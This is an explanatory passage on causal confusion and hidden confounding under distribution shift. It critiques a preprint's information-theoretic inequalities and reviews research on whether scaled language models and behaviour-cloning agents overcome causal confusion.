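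The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split what X and Y together reveal about the environment:

I(X, Y; E) = feature shift + concept shift = label shift + variation

Rearranged, this says

variation − feature shift = concept shift − label shift

If X causes Y, the inequalities make the left side zero or positive and the right side zero or negative, so they can both hold only if both sides are zero. The same is true if Y causes X. The claimed result therefore requires an exact coincidence that hidden confounding does not generally produce.

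The two towns are a counterexample to the inequality for the case where X causes Y. In nats, label shift is 0.168, concept shift is 0.098, feature shift is 0.091 and variation is 0.021. Both sides of the rearranged equation are −0.070, so variation is smaller than feature shift. Shorts have no effect on purchases in this example, but giving them a very small effect would hardly change the numbers.

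The argument wrongly assumes that a new dependence between X and the environment must increase the information X gives about the environment. Learning Y can create such a dependence, as Reddy and colleagues say, but it can also make X redundant. Once we know that someone bought an ice cream, we already have evidence of sun, so their shorts give us less information about the town. As a result, the pooled predictor gives 0.119 nats of information about purchases and its residual is zero, but the simplified formula gives a figure of 0.049.

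They also claim that adding a column that carries information about the outcome always lowers concept shift. Adding a good proxy often does, but not always. For example, a lamp might have two switches and be on when exactly one of them is up. The second switch is up half the time in each of two buildings, while the first is up 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. If a model has neither switch as an input, the correct prediction in both buildings is a 50% chance that the lamp is on. If the second switch is an input and is down, the correct prediction is 80% in one building and 20% in the other, so the extra column has created a concept shift.

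### A measurement above the possible maximum

The preprint also estimates these quantities on eight real datasets and takes the presence of every kind of shift as a sign of hidden confounding. For seven of the datasets, the estimated concept shift is around 2. A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, so its concept shift cannot be that large.

As a rough check, the last column of the table shows what concept shift would have to be, by the chain rule, if the preprint's three other estimates were right.

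| Dataset | Label shift | Feature shift | Variation | Concept shift, reported | Concept shift, from the chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.107 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health insurance | 0.412 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.019 | 0.114 | 0.117 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
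| Diabetes | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.183 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.293 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The cause may be the estimator, which measures distances between neighbouring data points. This technique is designed for continuous quantities, and yes-or-no outcomes produce many exact ties. The corrected values are only as accurate as the other columns, which come from the same software. Most of these datasets would have less concept shift than the two-town ice cream example, which has 0.141 bits.

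In this table, variation and feature shift differ by at most 0.053, so the two brackets in the general formula nearly cancel in these datasets. This near-cancellation is an empirical observation that the proof does not explain.

The version published at a 2026 conference keeps the disputed theory. Its slides, which list the lead author as Abbavaram, repeat both pairs of inequalities and the theorem that depends on them (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*). The code Reddy and colleagues released with the paper still includes the script for the table of shifts and uses the same estimation software.

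Their "sign consistency" measure also doesn't match its description. They describe it as how often a quantity moves in the helpful direction when accuracy improves, but the formula measures only whether it moves in that direction when the model receives more columns, regardless of accuracy. On this measure, IRM scores higher than the neural network for conditional informativeness (0.78 against 0.75), although IRM is much less accurate.

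The accuracies of the different methods, the results of Nastl and Hardt, and the simulations in which proxies reduced the error don't depend on any of this. The excess-loss floor is enough, without the theorem, to support the practical conclusion that a model should adapt to its environment when a hidden cause varies.

It is less certain whether hidden confounding explains why models that use all the columns do well. Reddy and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders. One plausible example is a state's economic policy, which may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. But the same pattern can arise without a confounder. If diabetes raises blood pressure in the same way everywhere, blood pressure is useful evidence of diabetes in every environment, and a model restricted to the causes of diabetes cannot use it.

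### Why strong scores for ERM fit the error floor

ERM's good results are consistent with the claim that pooled training has an unavoidable error, because the same minimum error applies to every rule that uses the same inputs, whichever method produced it. In the two-town example, ERM has an average excess loss of 0.098 nats, and the rule that Group DRO, REx and IRMv1 share has 0.099. A benchmark that compared only these methods would show a tie, but not how far they are from the best rule in each town.

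With unlimited data, no rule using the same inputs can have a lower average error than ERM on the training mixture, but this guarantee does not extend to new environments. ERM's good results in new environments suggest that the shifts in these datasets are seldom large enough, or of the right kind, for the robustness of a more cautious rule to outweigh the accuracy it gives up.

To see the remaining error, researchers have to train a second model on the new environment and compare it with the first. Liu and colleagues did this, but they trained their first model on data from a single environment. A pooled model would usually do better in a place that supplied part of its data, as it did in town B.

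The error may also not show up in accuracy at all. If the correct probability of "yes" is 90% in one place and 60% in another, a pooled model might predict 75% in both. "Yes" is then its best guess in both places, as it should be, so its accuracy is as high as possible even though its probabilities are off by 15 points. This error matters to a doctor who treats only patients above a certain level of risk.

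### Medical records from several sources

Clinical datasets often combine records from several hospitals. A record's source is a confounder if hospitals differ both in how their records look and in how common a diagnosis is. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call this confounding by provenance in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. They show that ERM is vulnerable to "provenance shift", in which the link between source and outcome changes, and they provide software for testing methods meant to reduce this vulnerability.

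A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 20% at another, and each hospital supplies half of the records. At both, a certain finding appears in the records of 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of patients without it. If a record's style reveals the hospital, ERM learns that a patient with the finding has a 94% chance of having the disease at the first hospital and 50% at the second. Both probabilities are correct, so the floor is zero.

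If referral patterns change and the two rates swap, the correct probabilities for patients with the finding swap too, and the ERM model is wrong by 44 points at each hospital. A model that ignored the style of the records would have predicted 80% at both. Before the change, when the ERM model was exactly right, this model would have been wrong by 14 points at the first hospital and 30 at the second. After the change, it would be wrong by 30 points at the first and 14 at the second.

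More records from before the change would not have helped, because the referral pattern, which is the hidden variable here, was the same in all of them. A hospital that tracks how common the disease is can still correct the model. At the first hospital, the odds of the disease among all patients fell from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16. Dividing the model's odds of 16:1 by 16 gives 1:1, the correct 50%. This works only if the finding is still as common as before among people with the disease and among people without it.

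## What large pretrained models show

*Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* (Kirk and Krueger, 2022) uses the ice cream example to question a popular plan for building very capable AI. The plan is to train ever larger networks by ERM on a fixed, very diverse dataset, such as internet text, and make only small adjustments afterwards. The paper argues that models built this way may be causally confused, however much data they see. Developers have since changed how they train and use language models, which weakens some of the argument's premises.

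### Three predictions

Many researchers expected scaling to produce systems that are highly competent, understand human concepts, and reason with those concepts. Kirk and Krueger thought causal confusion was likely to prevent reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to prevent understanding them, and even less likely to prevent high competence, though still likely enough to be worth considering. They saw competence and understanding as matters of capability, and reasoning with human concepts as a matter of alignment, meaning whether a system does what people intend. They worried that a capable system that is wrong about what causes what might skilfully pursue the wrong changes in the world.

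The argument also depends on a change in how the model is used. Offline training teaches a model to predict what people wrote or did, but developers then let it act, and its own outputs become part of its input. Kirk and Krueger cite earlier research on "delusions" in language models, in which a model writes a wrong word and then continues as if a human with more information had chosen it. A model would make the same mistake if it gave someone shorts and then treated the shorts as evidence of sunny weather.

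The later post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same argument. According to the post, a fixed dataset teaches a model P(Y given X), but acting well requires P(Y given do(X)), so developers who learn to train models through continual interaction should see further progress. One reader objected that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards, needs far more data than learning to predict text.

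### The replies

A commenter, Owain, replied that the training text is full of discussions of causality. To predict that text well, a model has to learn general principles, such as that correlation is not causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. The model could then make reasonable guesses about the effects of its own actions, and reinforcement learning on real interactions would improve those guesses. Owain added that people also learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments.

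One of the two authors answered that the claim could be about how models behave or how they reason internally. On behaviour, the author thought models would probably learn to imitate how people talk about causes, which takes some causal reasoning, but might not do it robustly. On internal reasoning, the author was "quite skeptical" but still found the claim plausible. Owain pointed out that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could already solve mathematical word problems that it had not been fine-tuned on. The author doubted that this was robust mathematics, but was much more optimistic about models with external tools. Models have since become very good at mathematics, so this example now supports Owain's point.

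Another reader argued that larger models compress their data better and that a confused pattern such as "shorts lead to ice cream" compresses poorly, so a large enough model should discard it in favour of the true causal structure. Whether this works depends on what the data contain. The two-town example can test the argument because log loss is also the length of the shortest code for the outcomes. If the records don't include the weather, encoding each person's purchase takes 0.690 nats without using clothes and 0.571 using them, so the best compressor keeps the confused pattern. If the records do include the weather, encoding takes 0.325 nats and clothes no longer help, so the best compressor drops them. Internet text often mentions the weather, which gives the argument some force for language models, but it fails for causes that nobody wrote down.

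A model could also learn both patterns. A third reader suggested that it would keep the misleading correlations for prediction while modelling the causes, because using both gives the lowest loss. A language model could then correctly explain that wearing shorts doesn't make people buy ice cream, and still use a character's shorts to guess whether they buy ice cream in a story.

The last suggestion was to keep fine-tuning the model wherever it is used. Kirk and Krueger accepted that this might be enough for prediction, but doubted that it could keep up with the rapid changes that occur when a model starts to act. A reader asked why the model wouldn't fail at first and then lose its confusion. Kirk and Krueger answered that further ERM may only teach it the new misleading correlations. For example, a model fine-tuned in town B would predict purchases there correctly but could still treat shorts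 as a cause of them. They thought continual online training would be better, but left open whether it would be enough.

In *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a reader objected that this was mainly a capability problem. The authors replied that they were addressing static pretraining, and that a superintelligent system would almost by definition not be causally confused. This concession weakens the case for treating it as an alignment problem, at least for the most capable systems.

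### How language models depart from the premises

The model in the two-town example receives one fact about one person, but a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, which may run to many pages. Each document comes from an environment, such as a website, a writer or a year, and its earlier words are evidence of which environment that is. Pretraining is therefore learning from context on a large scale, and diverse data do help with this.

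Two examples from the discussion of Kirk and Krueger's post show that a model can infer some hidden variables from text more easily than others. The model may not receive the web address of a text from the forum Reddit, but a few sentences of slang can make the source almost certain. Programs, however, seldom state the memory limit of the computer they have to run on, and two identical passages of code may need different continuations depending on that limit.

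In the formal model of *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026), each document has an unrecorded task or intent behind it, and a prompt makes one task the most probable. The paper defines a prompt's ambiguity as the uncertainty that remains about the task. A prompt with little ambiguity removes most of the error that a hidden variable would otherwise cause, but an ambiguous prompt does not.

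Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on interactive tasks, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. The model observes the results of its own actions, which a fixed dataset of other people's behaviour doesn't provide. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* found that explanations in words help models learn causal strategies without acting, but predicted that models fine-tuned through action would usually have more robust strategies.

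Interaction corrects a model's mistaken idea of what causes what, but doesn't remove concept shift. A model that handed out shorts at random in both towns would learn that shorts have no effect, as it would from observing people who chose their clothes by coin toss. It would still make wrong predictions in both towns if it had no information about which one it was in.

Today's models are a poor test of the claim about competence because offline ERM alone didn't produce them. They are highly capable, so causal confusion has not stopped the overall approach from working.

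### Causal questions about a text

*METER* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tests whether models can work out causal relations from a passage. Each of its 4,145 passages has three five-choice questions, one about what caused an event, one about what a new action would do, and one about what would have happened if the past had been different. To prevent models from relying on memory, Li and colleagues kept only pairs of events that three advanced models, without seeing the passage, agreed had no inherent causal link. The table gives accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

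| Model | Cause of an event | Effect of a new action | Different past |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.5% on the questions about a different past when given worked examples. Li and colleagues found that wrong answers about causes mostly came from irrelevant details in the passage, while wrong answers to the harder questions more often departed from what the passage said. Some of the drop may come from the answer key. The correct answers about causes came from existing human annotations, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the other two kinds of question, and people then checked and edited them.

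*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on 220 questions that involve long chains of consequences and have no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.4 broke each response into causal links and checked whether the response clearly supported each one. It also graded how well the response kept to the imagined premise and covered the important mechanisms. GPT-5.5 had the highest combined score, 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%. The lowest score was 52.0%. Common faults were missing steps and drifting back to real-world assumptions.

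These percentages don't measure how often the models were right. A response can lose points for leaving a true causal link implicit, and the same developer made the judge and the winning model. Stronger models have also appeared since both tests. Still, the results support the behavioural version of Owain's reply, since models trained largely on text can answer many causal questions about unfamiliar events. They are weaker evidence about Kirk and Krueger's prediction on reasoning with human concepts, because a good answer doesn't show what reasoning produced it.

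### Omitted variables in language models

A developer may have labelled text from one environment, a, and only unlabelled text from another, b. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study how hidden variables distort both the evaluation and the training of models in this situation. They count two kinds of information as omitted. Some facts, such as the traits of the person who wrote or labelled a text, are not in the text, so no model can read them from it. Others are in the text but missing from φ(X), the list of numbers a model uses to represent it, and a better model can recover these.

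The usual estimate of a model's loss in b combines two corrections:

estimated loss in b = average over a of [α × (loss − g)] + average over b of g

Here α is the probability of a text's representation φ(X) in b divided by its probability in a, and g is the loss that a second model predicts from φ(X). The estimate is doubly robust, meaning it is correct if either α or g is correct. But both use only φ(X), so the estimate assumes that no other systematic difference between the environments affects the loss. Lin and colleagues instead assume that the expected loss given the full text X and the hidden variable Z is the same in both environments, and that everything found in b can also occur in a.

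Including X and Z would change both α and g. The error in the estimate is the average product of these two changes, which equals their correlation times the size of each:

error = ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

In the two-town example, a model trained in town A has a log loss of 0.853 in town B. The standard estimate of that loss is only 0.621, because it is adjusted for the smaller number of people in shorts in town B but still based on purchases from town A.

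| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error when predicting the loss from φ(X) | 0.51 |
| ν | Root mean square of the weights α | 1.35 |
| C_Y | C_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted variables explain | 0.53 |
| C_D | C_D² is the proportional rise in the mean square of α when it includes the omitted variables | 1.12 |
| ρ | Correlation between the changes in α and g | 0.57 |

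Their product is 0.232, exactly the amount by which the estimate is too low. The paper defines ρ as the square of this correlation, which must be a mistake, because the squared value would give a bound of 0.131 for the two towns, less than the actual error.

A developer can calculate σ and ν from the data but has to assume values for the other three. Lin and colleagues suggest removing some known features from the model and measuring how much the estimates change, which gives a rough idea of how strong an omitted variable might be. Adding the resulting error to the standard estimate gives a worst-case loss, which the developer can report or train a model to minimise. For squared error and log loss, the outcome enters the loss only through a product with the model's output, so g can predict the outcome itself. This makes training easier and applies to regression, classification and text generation.

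Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model, on MATH, a set of competition problems that it had probably seen in training. The new environments were two altered versions of MATH, one with superficial changes and a harder one whose problems need different reasoning. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so for the harder version. To measure the strength of the omitted variables, they increased ρ × C_Y × C_D until the worst-case loss matched the actual loss. On the harder version, the product needed was lowest when GPT-4.1 supplied the representation, and higher for older, smaller networks and for systems that count words from fixed lists.

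This appears to be because GPT-4.1 could tell the original problems from the harder ones, while most of the others had ν² close to 1, the value for identical distributions. One word-list system had a large negative estimate of ν², which is impossible for an average of squares, so its result is unusable. The text of a mathematics problem determines its answer, so the omitted information was mostly in the text or concerned what GPT-4.1 had memorised. The experiment therefore shows that a stronger representation helps with information that is present, but it doesn't test a cause that is absent from the text.

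The training experiments bear more directly on the argument about hidden causes, but they use simple linear models. In one, Lin and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of office products. They generated an artificial outcome from ten features of the text and hid a random selection of those features in each of 100 runs. Training for the worst case outperformed the standard correction by a wider margin when the hidden features were more important.

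In two other experiments, the omitted variables were unknown. One model predicted how positive a sentence seems to readers. It was trained on sentences their writers meant to be positive and tested on sentences their writers meant to be negative. The other model detected hate speech, and was trained on data from Reddit and tested on data from the social network Gab. Lin and colleagues tried 11 values of ρ × C_Y × C_D. As the value increased, performance improved and then declined, peaking at about 0.8 for the sentences and 0.06 for hate speech. The value for the two towns would be 0.34.

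They infer that hidden variables matter much more for the sentences, which is plausible because the text doesn't fully reveal the writer's intention. But a cautious training objective can also help by reducing overfitting, so the position of the peak is an uncertain measure of how much hidden variables matter. Finding the peak also requires labelled data from the new environment, and a developer who assumes too large a value could get a worse model than the standard correction gives.

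### Causal confusion and scale in behaviour cloning

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, report that larger models and datasets reduce causal confusion in behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded actions. They began with a toy driving task. The input shows whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. The expert brakes exactly when there is an obstacle, but obstacles last for several steps, so the brake light also predicts braking. Deeper networks learned to rely on the obstacle sooner. A linear model made no progress, although a linear rule could solve the task.

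The large experiment used about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours, of people playing 3D video games. Yue and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of these data. The models predicted the player's next action from the screen images and the player's past actions. A model can do this fairly well just by repeating the last action.

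To measure how much the models relied on the images, Yue and colleagues randomly replaced half of the frames, on average, with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the past actions unchanged. Their "causality score" is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the replacement. The score generally rose with model and dataset size, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. The scores were around 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so chance does not explain the ranking.

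The score shows that a model uses the images, but not that it uses the right parts of them. The score also kept rising after the models had begun to overfit. The training data weren't entirely passive, because Yue and colleagues included some, under 1%, in which a person took over when an earlier model got stuck.

More importantly, the toy task has no hidden cause. The obstacle is always visible and predicts braking perfectly, so ERM's ideal rule is already the causal one, and scale only helps a network reach it. The result changes if the camera sometimes misses the obstacle. In an example with 1,000 frames, 300 contain an obstacle. In 270 of these, the obstacle was also there one frame earlier, so the brake light is on. The light is also on in 30 of the 700 frames without an obstacle, because one was there just before. If the camera misses an obstacle 20% of the time, it shows a clear road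 with the brake light on in 84 frames, and the expert brakes in 54 of them.

A model of any size that sees only the current frame and the brake light should therefore predict braking with a probability of 64%. If it drives the car and always takes the more likely action, then after braking once it will see the brake light on and keep braking, even on an empty road. Giving the model earlier frames would help, since the camera would probably have captured the obstacle in one of them.

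In the fitted curve for the largest game-playing model, loss also approaches a floor as the training data grows. The floor is 1.111, where 1 would mean perfect prediction, and halving the remaining distance to it takes about 19 times as much data. The gap between 1.111 and 1 may come partly from unrecorded causes, such as what the player was planning, and partly from chance.

### When the prompt lacks the deciding fact

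Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove that there is a similar error floor when a prompt can't carry enough information to tell a user's possible tasks apart. Their example is a patient who reports pain on a scale from 1 to 10. The real severity, Z, lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the right intensity of treatment is normally distributed around Z with variance σ². A prediction centred on μ then has an excess log loss of

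(Z − μ)² / (2σ²)

Each number on the scale covers a range of severities 0.1 wide. The best prediction is the middle of the range, and the variance of Z within it is 0.1²/12, so the lowest possible average excess loss is 1/(2400σ²). If σ is 0.1, this is about 0.042 nats.

The same limit applies to a doctor who hears only the number. But it applies to a single message, and a conversation can contain several. A follow-up question that reveals which half of the range the pain is in would cut the floor to a quarter of its value, or about 0.010 nats. Mguni and colleagues suggest that images and external memory could also help, but point out that a model's internal representation has limited capacity too.

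In the two-town example, a model can reduce its loss by asking a good question. A model given only what a person is wearing can hedge its prediction, with an average loss of 0.571 nats. The loss falls to 0.474 if the user names the town, and to 0.325 if the user says whether the sun is out or the model looks it up.

Models don't always look for missing information, even when they could find it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 tasks in simulated settings. Each request seems simple, but the right solution depends on something the user didn't mention, such as a privacy boundary or an accessibility need, which the model can discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of the tasks. Newer models may do better. Unlike the error floor, these failures are avoidable, because the model could have found the deciding fact.
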